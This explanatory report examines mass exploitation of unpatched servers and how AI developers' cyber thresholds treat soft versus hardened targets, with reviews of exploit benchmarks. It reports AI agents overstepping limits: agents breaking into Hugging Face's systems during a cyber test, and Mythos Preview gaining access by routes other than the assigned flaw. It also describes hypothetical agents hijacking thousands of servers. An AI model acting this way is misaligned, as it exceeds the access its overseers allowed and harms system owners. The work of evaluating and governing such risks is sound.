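# Mass exploitation of unpatched systems and the definition of AI cyber thresholds

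## What are mass exploitation, soft targets and cyber thresholds?

Mass exploitation is the use of one software flaw or attack method against many computer systems, which the attacker picks because they are vulnerable rather than because of who owns them. A cyber threshold is a stated level of hacking ability in an AI model at which the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards or halt. The most severe thresholds that AI developers have published mostly concern attacks on well-defended systems or the discovery of previously unknown flaws. Mass exploitation often requires neither, because so many machines lack fixes that already exist. This leaves open whether the threshold for catastrophic ability should cover a model that can break into a great many weak systems, or only one that can breach a strong system.

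### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone read private data, alter a system or knock it offline. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the rulebook for the public catalogue of such flaws, gives a similar definition. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit can appear years after the flaw itself, as happened with a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

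The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives a first-hand history of the flaw. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP. While fixing one of the reported problems, a developer noticed signs of another. If a web request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. The developers suspected that an attacker could use this, but found no concrete way to do it. Every proposed fix caused problems elsewhere, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, twelve days into a new audit, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an outsider without a password could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. Whittaker partly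 credits AI tools for Calif's success in turning the bug into a working exploit.

Until a fix came out, this was a zero-day, meaning a flaw that is unknown to the software's maker or has no fix yet. PHP's developers had known of the underlying problem for two years, so the flaw counted as a zero-day because it had no fix.

People who find a zero-day usually keep it quiet for a while. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the software's maker privately and agree to publish nothing until a deadline, usually 90 days later, so that a fix can come out first. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of AI systems in vulnerability research, that this practice is based on the assumption that discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days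 each year. Two teams reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, which fits that assumption badly, although it is only one case.

People use a catalogue number, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations, often the software's own maker, assign the numbers, and under the CVE Program's rules they should do so whether or not a fix is available. A CVE record can be reserved, published or rejected, as board members discuss in the CVE Program's *We Speak CVE* podcast. Reserving a number lets the people preparing a fix refer to the flaw before it is made public.

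This arrangement depends on secrecy, which broke down in the PHP case. On 20 October 2026, two days before the planned release, the numbers for this flaw and a related one began to circulate online. The pair became known as PHP2Shell. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) recounts how the leak and a broken embargo turned a planned update into an emergency. Some site owners took their websites down as a precaution. The PHP project released its fixes on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October.

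Once the fix was released, the zero-day became an n-day (also called a one-day), a publicly disclosed flaw that still works against systems whose owners have not applied the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system. It varies from system to system, and on some the fix is never installed. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP's maintainers publish no official fix for versions 8.1 and older, so owners of those servers have to move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting parts of their websites. Owners who updated in October had to update again because the first fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete and the project had to release a second, as Arghire (2026) reported on 19 November in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

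The release of a security fix can begin the most dangerous period for owners who are slow to install it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. WordPress, the website-building software, released a security fix on 17 July 2026. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that the firm's network of decoy servers had received no requests of the relevant kind in the ten days before the fix. The first probe arrived at 08:12 UTC on 18 July, and the firm logged 2,055 sessions in the first three hours of 19 July. ELLIO infers from the speed that attackers worked backwards from the fix. The data come from one company's sensors, so attacks elsewhere could have started earlier.

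Installation tends to be much slower than that. Lbath and colleagues note that in enterprises, a patch for client software (the programs on employees' own machines) can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. They also cite a measurement across 8.4 million vulnerable hosts, in which silent automatic updates reached half the machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. For 2025, they quote a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities attackers were known to be using.

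WordPress shortened its own patching gap by forcing automatic updates on sites affected by the wp2shell flaw, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Wordfence's firewall had blocked over 11 million attempts to exploit the flaw, but the firm expected that most sites were no longer vulnerable, according to its *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026). PHP2Shell also drew millions of attempts, but Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that on 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials had yet to see one succeed. Exploitation was confirmed later, still without mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The number of attempts is therefore poor evidence of the number of victims.

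### Soft targets and hardened targets

A soft target is a system that attackers can break into using known flaws, weak passwords or default settings. A hardened target is fully updated, configured according to good practice and monitored by defenders. Both terms describe a particular installation of a program, not the program itself.

Most real systems fall somewhere between soft and hardened. Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents internally, is an example. In July 2026 Shadowserver, a watchdog group that scans the internet for exposed machines, was tracking nearly 10,000 SharePoint servers reachable from the internet, and more than 800 of them lacked the fixes for two flaws that attackers were already using, according to a news item in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. The rest did not have those two flaws, but they were not necessarily hardened, since some will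 have had weak passwords or nobody reading the logs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that there is limited consensus on what counts as a security "best practice".

Soft targets are plentiful. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 511,000 internet-facing servers ran versions of Microsoft's IIS web server that had reached the end of their supported life. Over 227,000 of those were also past the extended period for security updates.

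Some weaknesses that make a system a soft target never appear in the CVE catalogue. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-understood change that an authorised user makes to the settings should not. So if an administrator switches off the password check on a database, the database becomes a soft target without a CVE number, and a tool that only compares software versions with CVE records may well miss it.

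Hardening a system protects it against n-days, but much less against zero-days. On 20 October 2026, a perfectly maintained server running an affected version of PHP had the same flaw as a neglected one, because no fix existed. Two days later, the maintained server's owner could have removed the flaw, while the neglected server still had it. This difference is why discussions of advanced attackers so often mention zero-days and hardened targets together. If an organisation has installed every fix, an attacker needs an unknown flaw, a stolen password or a mistake by somebody inside.

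A system's hardness is also separate from its importance. A regional hospital may keep patient records on a server that nobody has updated in three years, while a hobbyist may have a well-defended machine that holds only holiday photographs. The two are easy to confuse because people expect important systems to have good defences. Testing whether a model can breach a hardened target measures how difficult an attack it can carry out, not how serious the consequences could be. A model that could not breach anything hard may still be able to disrupt a hospital.

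### Mass exploitation, targeted intrusions and worms

In a targeted intrusion, the attacker picks a victim, such as a defence contractor, and looks for a way in, trying one method after another, sometimes for months. In mass exploitation, the attacker already has a way in and looks for systems where it works. If one server resists, the attacker loses almost nothing by moving on to the next, which may be vulnerable. For example, *WP-SHELLSTORM* (Falcon Internet, 2026) describes a crew that scanned millions of sites, planted hidden access on about 25,000 of them, and sold that access.

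Mass exploitation can also use new flaws. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, about two months before its maker released a fix in April 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *One Zero-Day, 40,000 Servers*. During those months, even careful owners had no patch to install. Still, the dispute over thresholds is mainly about n-days and neglected machines, since most developers would already consider a model that finds its own zero-days a severe risk.

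A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. It can carry out mass exploitation, but most mass exploitation needs no worm. Instead, an operator, or a program under the operator's control, attacks each target from machines the operator already has. A worm can spread much faster. If an operator's tools break into 100 servers an hour, reaching 20,000 takes 200 hours, or about eight days. If a worm starts on one machine and every infected machine infects two others each hour, the total triples hourly and reaches 19,683 after nine hours. Real worms slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines. An operator can also stop the attack, avoid hospitals or concentrate on the richest victims, whereas the author of a worm may have no way to stop it.

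### What a cyber threshold does

The developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes how the cyber part usually works. A developer first maps how an attacker could use a model to do serious harm and which steps of the attack are hardest without it. The developer then states a threshold, tests its models for the relevant abilities, and judges whether the results meet the threshold. If they do, the framework calls for further assessment, safeguards such as refusing certain requests or monitoring use more closely, or restrictions on developing and releasing the model.

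A threshold can be based on different measures. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean a more dangerous model. People ultimately care about the probability and size of harm, but nobody can estimate them reliably. A developer can also define a harmful scenario and assess how much the model would help bring it about. Most developers use capability, meaning what the model can do, as a workable compromise.

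The relevant measure is marginal uplift, the amount a model adds to an attacker's results beyond what existing tools provide. Free programs can already scan for outdated servers, and ready-made exploits for many n-days circulate publicly, so a model's capability alone doesn't show how much it helps attackers. Several frameworks require the uplift to be "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what such words cover.

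A threshold's anchor is the kind of attack it takes as its reference case for "severe". The anchor shapes the tests. If it is an attack on a hardened network, the natural test is a simulated company with every fix installed and alarms running. A model that fails that test stays below the threshold, even if it could have taken over thousands of neglected servers. The Forum observes that several frameworks mention well-defended systems and that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. It leaves open how to treat uplift that adds up across many novice attackers. The dispute is about what belongs in the top tier, and because many frameworks have several tiers, a model below the top one may still face safeguards.

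### Two invented cases

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the choice. An agent here is an AI model that plans and carries out a long task by itself, using ordinary software tools.

The first agent is told to take control of as many small-business web servers as it can. All of them run an online-shop program with a flaw that the maker fixed five months ago. The agent finds the servers, adapts a public exploit to each installation, and within a week has hidden access to 20,000 of them. The owners are bakeries, dentists, garages and a few accountants who keep their clients' tax records on the same machine. The agent discovers no new flaw, and it doesn't have to outwit any defenders because nobody is monitoring the servers.

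The second agent has one target, a bank that has installed every available fix and employs a team to monitor its network day and night. After three weeks of work, the agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the bank's remote-access software. It gets in without setting off the alarms and reaches the systems that handle payments.

If the bank is the anchor, only the second agent crosses the threshold. If the 20,000 servers are the anchor, the first agent crosses it and the second probably does too, though it might cost too much to run at that scale. If the second agent uses $100,000 of computing per target, attacking 20,000 targets would cost $2 billion. A model could have deep skill without being cheap to use at scale, or the reverse.

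Neither story specifies how much damage is done. The 20,000 breaches might be little more than nuisances. They might also produce a correlated loss, in which many victims are hit together because of a shared cause, here the same flaw in the same shop program. Every victim would then need help in the same week from the same few repair firms and insurers. It is also unclear why no one had already breached the 20,000 soft servers. One common answer is attacker scarcity, the assumption that there are too few skilled attackers to pursue most of the targets open to them. If scarcity has been protecting the bakeries and the dentists, an agent that does the work of many attackers would remove that protection, even if it never became good enough to threaten the bank.

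## Which targets do AI developers' cyber thresholds name?

The agent that took control of 20,000 neglected servers would not meet OpenAI's top cyber threshold or either of Meta's two hacking thresholds, because all three require zero-days or a well-protected target. OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, probably does cover the agent, and Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's thresholds could be read to cover it. The frameworks can therefore cover mass exploitation, but rarely at the most severe level.

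### The wording of six frameworks

The table below shows what each threshold requires. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which it was still applying in September 2026. The other five companies' wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members, which dates from 15 April 2025 or later because it includes the text OpenAI adopted that day. Some of the wording may have changed since the survey. Anthropic, for instance, updated its policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

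The last column applies each threshold to the 20,000 servers. It is an interpretation of the wording, and the companies might decide differently.

| Threshold | Target | Type of flaw or attack | Would the 20,000 servers count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened targets", or none specified | End-to-end attacks, or automated discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Probably |
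| OpenAI, Critical | "Many hardened real-world critical systems", or "hardened targets" | Zero-days, or novel attack strategies | No |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | A company network protected to best practice | Automated break-in from start to finish | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Popular, current software that follows good security practice | Critical zero-days | No |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Individuals and companies | Fraud and scams on a large scale | Only if the attacker used them for fraud |
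| Microsoft, High | None required; critical infrastructure is an example | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example with zero-days | Depends on the damage |
| Microsoft, Critical | None specified for low-skilled attackers; "hardened targets" for experts | "Major vulnerabilities", or novel strategies | Possibly |
| Amazon | None specified | New, high-value vulnerabilities | No |
| Anthropic | None specified | "Sophisticated destructive" attacks, for example with zero-days | Unclear |
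| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | None specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" | If the harm is large enough |

Only OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft mention hardened or well-protected targets, while every company except Google DeepMind refers to zero-days or newly discovered flaws. A threshold that requires a hardened target excludes neglected servers, whatever flaw the attacker uses. If it instead requires a new flaw, it excludes n-days but could cover a model that finds an unknown flaw in the software of a neglected server.

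Meta's Cyber 1 threshold has the most clearly defined target. Its example is a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, so n-days and guessed passwords should not let an attacker in.

Cyber 2 covers popular software, so the number of potential victims matters to some extent. But to meet the threshold, a model must find and exploit the flaw before defenders can find and fix it. The attacks on WordPress sites in July 2026 would probably fall outside this threshold, because they appear to have begun after the fix came out.

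Meta also has a threshold based purely on scale. Cyber 3 covers widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, and a model can meet it without breaching anything well defended. Meta therefore already accepts that many small harms can add up to something severe. It is not obvious why this should apply to a bakery that pays a fake invoice but not to one whose files a criminal has encrypted. One possible reason is that AI gives scammers more marginal uplift. A scammer has to hold a convincing conversation with each victim, which takes much less work with a language model, whereas free tools already automate much of the work of attacking outdated servers. If AI agents also make those attacks much easier, the distinction becomes harder to defend.

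Amazon's threshold names no hardened target, but the model must help a moderately skilled person both discover new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. A model that could exploit every vulnerability within minutes of its publication would not qualify on that basis alone. Anthropic's looser wording gives an incomplete list of examples: zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. Mass exploitation could be another example, but the attack must also be "sophisticated", and the attack on the 20,000 servers was not very sophisticated.

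Microsoft has four levels, and a model can reach the highest, Critical, in two ways. One concerns expert attackers who use novel strategies against hardened targets. The other concerns a low-skilled attacker whom the model helps to "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities", with no mention of how well defended the target is. "Identify" could mean only discovering a flaw that nobody knew about, or it could include working out which known flaw a server has. The agent with the 20,000 servers may well qualify as Critical under the broader reading, but not under the narrower one.

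Microsoft's lower levels make the broader interpretation a little more plausible. At Medium, a model partly automates tasks such as finding and planning attacks on generic targets, but does not carry them out. An agent that breaks into thousands of servers exceeds Medium, so Microsoft has to place it at High, which requires highly disruptive or destructive attacks, place it at Critical, or treat it as falling between two levels.

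Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm and makes no distinction between soft and hardened targets. A million small breaches and one very large breach could both meet it. This seems closer to what people care about, but to test a model, Google DeepMind still has to make the difficult choice of which attacks it should attempt, and estimate how much harm the model's help would add. If the testers choose only well-defended networks, they will in effect limit the threshold to hardened targets, even though its text does not.

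### One attacker or many

The Frontier Model Forum finds that most frameworks have converged on two concerns: a model that helps people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. Both have a lot to do with scale. The Forum warns that autonomous systems could work continuously and attack many targets at once, without being limited by a human operator's time. It also suggests that developers look at past catastrophes when mapping threats, and both of its examples, NotPetya and the Morris Worm, were worms. The possibility of many simultaneous victims is thus part of the reasoning behind the thresholds, though few of them refer to it.

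The frameworks also tend to describe the help a model gives to one attacker. Amazon refers to "a moderately skilled actor" and Microsoft to "a low-skilled actor". If a model helped 1,000 novices break into 20 servers each, the total would again be 20,000 servers, but no single novice would have done anything that looks catastrophic. The Forum leaves this cumulative uplift as an open question.

This matters for testing because a typical evaluation has one model attempt one task at a time. The result can show that a novice with the model could breach a particular server. To estimate the total harm, a developer would also need to know how many people would try, how many servers have the same weakness and how quickly their owners would respond, none of which is a property of the model. A developer that wants a threshold based on capability alone therefore has a practical reason to prefer one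 difficult target, even if it agrees that the total harm is what matters.

### Where OpenAI places mass exploitation

OpenAI's High threshold comes closest to describing mass exploitation. A model reaches it if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole attacks on targets that are "reasonably hardened", or by automating both the discovery of "operationally relevant" flaws and their use in attacks. OpenAI worries that such models could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by increasing the volume of existing kinds of attack.

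The threshold does not define "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant". In ordinary language, a five-month-old flaw that still gives access to 20,000 servers is highly relevant to an attacker's operations. The word "discovery" fits the example less well, since the agent did not discover the flaw. However, OpenAI introduces the two ways of removing bottlenecks with "including", which suggests that other ways could count. The agent does seem to have removed a bottleneck, since it adapted an exploit to thousands of slightly different installations in a week.

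It would be very hard to classify the same agent as Critical, even if it attacked far more servers. OpenAI reserves High for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for those that create a qualitatively new route with "no ready precedent". Mass exploitation has many precedents, so a much larger wave would still be an existing type of attack, even if losses reached the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI uses to define severe harm. Classifying the agent as Critical would require arguing that a large enough increase in scale makes the threat qualitatively new.

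OpenAI accepts something like that argument elsewhere in the framework. It tracks a category of capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A harm counts as new if it was not previously possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. By this standard, an untrained person who breaches 20,000 servers for a few hundred dollars could be doing something new, although skilled criminals did similar things before. The Critical threshold makes no such allowance for scale or cost.

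OpenAI sets the stricter standard because it considers novel attacks generally the most serious threat, since they are unpredictable and scarce. It also fears that one person or group could use a model able to exploit all software to attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. These are good reasons to include zero-days in the top level, but they do not show that familiar attacks could never be as harmful.

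OpenAI's requirements depend on the level a model reaches. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, security controls during development, and protection against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development even if OpenAI never intends to release the model, and the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified suitable ones. A model that was exceptionally good at mass exploitation but poor at everything else in the cyber category could therefore stay in training without triggering that halt.

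OpenAI later gave a narrower account of High. In a statement reported by Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (10 December 2025), OpenAI said that it meant models that could either develop working zero-day exploits for use over a network against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial facilities. The agent with the 20,000 servers fits neither description, because it used a known flaw against poorly defended servers and had no need for stealth. Yet Axios saw the main danger as that many more people might become able to carry out cyberattacks, and added that longer periods of autonomous work could enable brute-force attacks. Those concerns fit the original wording of High better than they fit OpenAI's later account.

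*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and criticized its emphasis on automation. A model could greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work, which the commentary described as frightening enough. It also called the Critical threshold "extremely high". Less than seventeen months after adopting the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced that a model had met it.

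OpenAI may not have needed to settle exactly what High means. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It also has a policy of sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. That caution makes the vague wording less dangerous, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from a High rating alone which kind of attack the company had in mind.

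A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is more explicit about where mass attacks fall. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks. The newer document has three cyber tiers.

Tier 1, the lowest, covers help equivalent to public resources, as well as material technical help with attacks that use known methods. Its examples include requests for published exploit information and "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". Tier 2 largely repeats the High threshold, but specifies that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. Its examples include automating existing cyberattacks and increasing their volume. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word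 for word.

A campaign against many organisations can appear in the lowest tier because the tiers mainly measure what the model contributes. If a criminal already has an exploit and a list of victims, and asks a model to fix a bug in the script that runs the exploit against the list, the model's contribution is small even if the campaign is large. If the model finds the victims, adapts the exploit and runs the campaign, the case looks much more like Tier 2.

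Even then, the fit is imperfect, because the Tier 2 examples combine greater volume with technical novelty in discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. An agent that runs the same old exploit 20,000 times involves little novelty. OpenAI presumably does not require a model to match every example, but nothing in the three tiers suggests that enough victims would move a model from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

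### The first Critical rating

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows how the hardened anchor works in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It slowed the model's development and release. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

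On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The main evidence came from expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a prepared web file, the attack escaped the sandbox, which is meant to isolate web content from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's limited access into full control.

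Astra also used two zero-days during a test meant to cover known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. That result is further evidence that the model is very capable, but exploiting known flaws is not enough for a Critical rating.

The evidence for deep technical skill is strong, because browsers and operating systems are among the software that defenders work hardest to protect. It is less clear whether the evidence meets the exact wording of the Critical threshold. One of the two routes to Critical requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, "without human intervention". OpenAI's announcement describes successes against a browser, an operating system and V8, which is part of a browser. It summarises Astra as able to work across many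 well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly weaker condition. OpenAI based the rating on its whole investigation. It seems reasonable to expect that a model able to break these products could break many others, but that is a judgement.

Later tests are relevant to the other route, which requires novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such attacks on a simulated corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed all 12 tests. The original GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed them all. The simulated network resembles the one in Meta's Cyber 1 threshold, so the best models now seem to be at or near Meta's threshold as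 well as OpenAI's.

The choice of anchor now matters most for weaker models. OpenAI already rates the Astra models Critical, so adding mass exploitation to the definition would not raise their level, but it could raise a weaker model's. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete the attack on AISI's network under the conditions tested, but that result does not measure how many neglected servers the model could take over, or at what cost.

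The targets that a threshold names can also affect the safeguards on a model that has crossed it. For Astra, OpenAI described the misuse that its safeguards must prevent as developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A request to attack thousands of neglected servers with an old exploit fits neither description, but OpenAI's safeguards extend beyond those two cases. In tests of attempts to get round cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The overall refusal rate does not show how well these protections work against mass exploitation.

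OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating. OpenAI had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The Critical rating led to delays and stricter protections but did not prevent the release.

### The planned changes to OpenAI's framework

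On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the final rating, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework itself. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One reason for the change was the evidence about Astra. The other was a July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

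The changes OpenAI described concern how it controls models during training and use. It wanted the framework to bring together monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended). It also wanted the framework to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they operate in. That could eventually lead to new cyber thresholds, but the announcement contains no proposal to add soft targets or change the definition of Critical.

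OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its 2025 framework by 18 November 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for its training practices. None of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November announces a replacement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses terms from the 2025 framework in its sections on "Tracked Categories" and on the assessment of Critical cyber capabilities. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, Critical in cybersecurity.

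The following day, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the new measures as wider monitoring, stronger barriers between models and the internet, and a system that stops a model's work within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. These measures could limit the damage from a model's attacks on either soft or hardened targets, but they do not change which attacks count towards a Critical rating.

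## How well do AI agents exploit known vulnerabilities?

Researchers have tested AI agents on known flaws since 2024. The best agents can now write working exploits even for flaws in a browser engine, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have followed within months. But most tests end once the exploit works, so it is less clear how many real systems an agent could take over.

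### The first test, in 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested agents on 15 one-day flaws in real software, including WordPress plugins, Python packages and a tool for running programs in isolated containers. They rebuilt each vulnerable program in a closed environment and checked by hand whether the agent had exploited the flaw.

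The agent was simple, at 91 lines of code. It ran a language model in a loop in which the model chose an action, received the result and chose the next. It could use a web browser, a command line, web search, files and a code interpreter, and it had instructions to be creative and not give up. It also received the CVE description, which often explains the flaw without giving the steps of an attack.

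OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when given a description of each, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none, even with the descriptions. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none.

The 87% figure includes every flaw that was exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. An average attempt cost $3.52, so a successful exploit cost $3.52 ÷ 0.40 = $8.80. Fang and colleagues guessed that a human expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25. The 87% figure is more relevant to a server that nobody watches, where failed attempts use little more than computing time, but the 40% figure is better for a monitored network, because four failed attempts could alert the defenders before the fifth one works.

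The large drop without the description matters less for mass exploitation, because the attacker usually starts from a known flaw. But it shows how weak GPT-4 was at finding flaws by itself. GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases, but could exploit only one of those. It also tended to settle on one type of attack and never try another, so Fang and colleagues suggested adding a planning module and several cooperating agents.

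The sample was small and contained only flaws that the researchers could reproduce in open-source programs, about half of them rated high or critical in severity. The agent may also have found published exploit code through web search. This possibility makes it harder to tell how much of the success was due to the model, although real attackers can search the web too. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended.

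The comparison with existing tools is the weakest part of the study. Fang and colleagues could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they note that the scanners cannot carry out exploits autonomously. The scanners' success rate of zero is therefore a poor baseline for marginal uplift. A better baseline would be a moderately skilled person with the same description and a search engine. The study also had no defenders, but that is fair for a test of soft targets.

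### Crashes and working exploits

Later benchmarks cover many more flaws, but their scores are hard to compare because they define success differently. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best agents solved up to 13% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of web application flaws. This is so far below 87% that the 2024 sample was probably easy, although differences in set-up could explain part of the gap.

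Many benchmarks require an agent only to cause a crash. In CyberGym, which has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, an agent mainly has to produce an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) used a similar measure for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most cloud servers. It tested an agent on 100 flaws from a Google programme that pays people for kernel exploits, so somebody had already shown that each flaw was exploitable. For each flaw, the agent received only the fix. It could read the kernel's source code, run a vulnerable copy and inspect it with a debugger, but could not search the internet.

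The better of two OpenAI models crashed the kernel in 56 of the 100 cases on its first run, averaging about $4 and 19 minutes per case. Repeated attempts at the failed cases raised the total to 64. Pu and colleagues checked the first run's successes by hand because a crash can come from a different flaw. They counted cheating as failure.

A crash shows that the agent understands the flaw well enough to trigger it. But an attacker who wants to steal data or install ransomware needs control of the machine, and turning a crash into control can take most of the work. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure how far an agent gets. It uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and awards credit for 16 separate abilities. For the most basic, the agent only has to reach the faulty code. It then has to trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, extend that control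 beyond the sandbox, and finally run code of its own choosing. The agent gets the fix and up to 300 turns. To check a claim such as "can read any memory", the grading program hides a random value in memory and tests whether the exploit retrieves it.

In May 2026, eight publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one of the 41 flaws and only in OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model restricted to selected partners, did so on 18. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 when it includes additional runs in which the test software prompted the model to use all its turns. The paper compares the top score on a flaw to taking over one browser tab, which is still short of taking over the computer.

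Less than four months later, Astra scored 100%. Since Astra could have seen exploits for these older flaws during training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less output. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain most of its ability. OpenAI tested Astra with the wider cyber access that it reserves for approved security work, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

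ExploitGym covers a broader range of software, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. An agent has to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a secret. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the assigned flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, about 17%, compared with 15 tasks for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The two-hour limit made the test harder, but the testers also made it easier by switching off some of the usual protections.

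Mythos Preview actually retrieved the secret on 226 tasks. In the other 69 cases, it got in without using the flaw being tested, so the benchmark gave it no credit. This scoring makes sense for measuring skill with a particular flaw, but the other 69 break-ins would be just as useful to a criminal.

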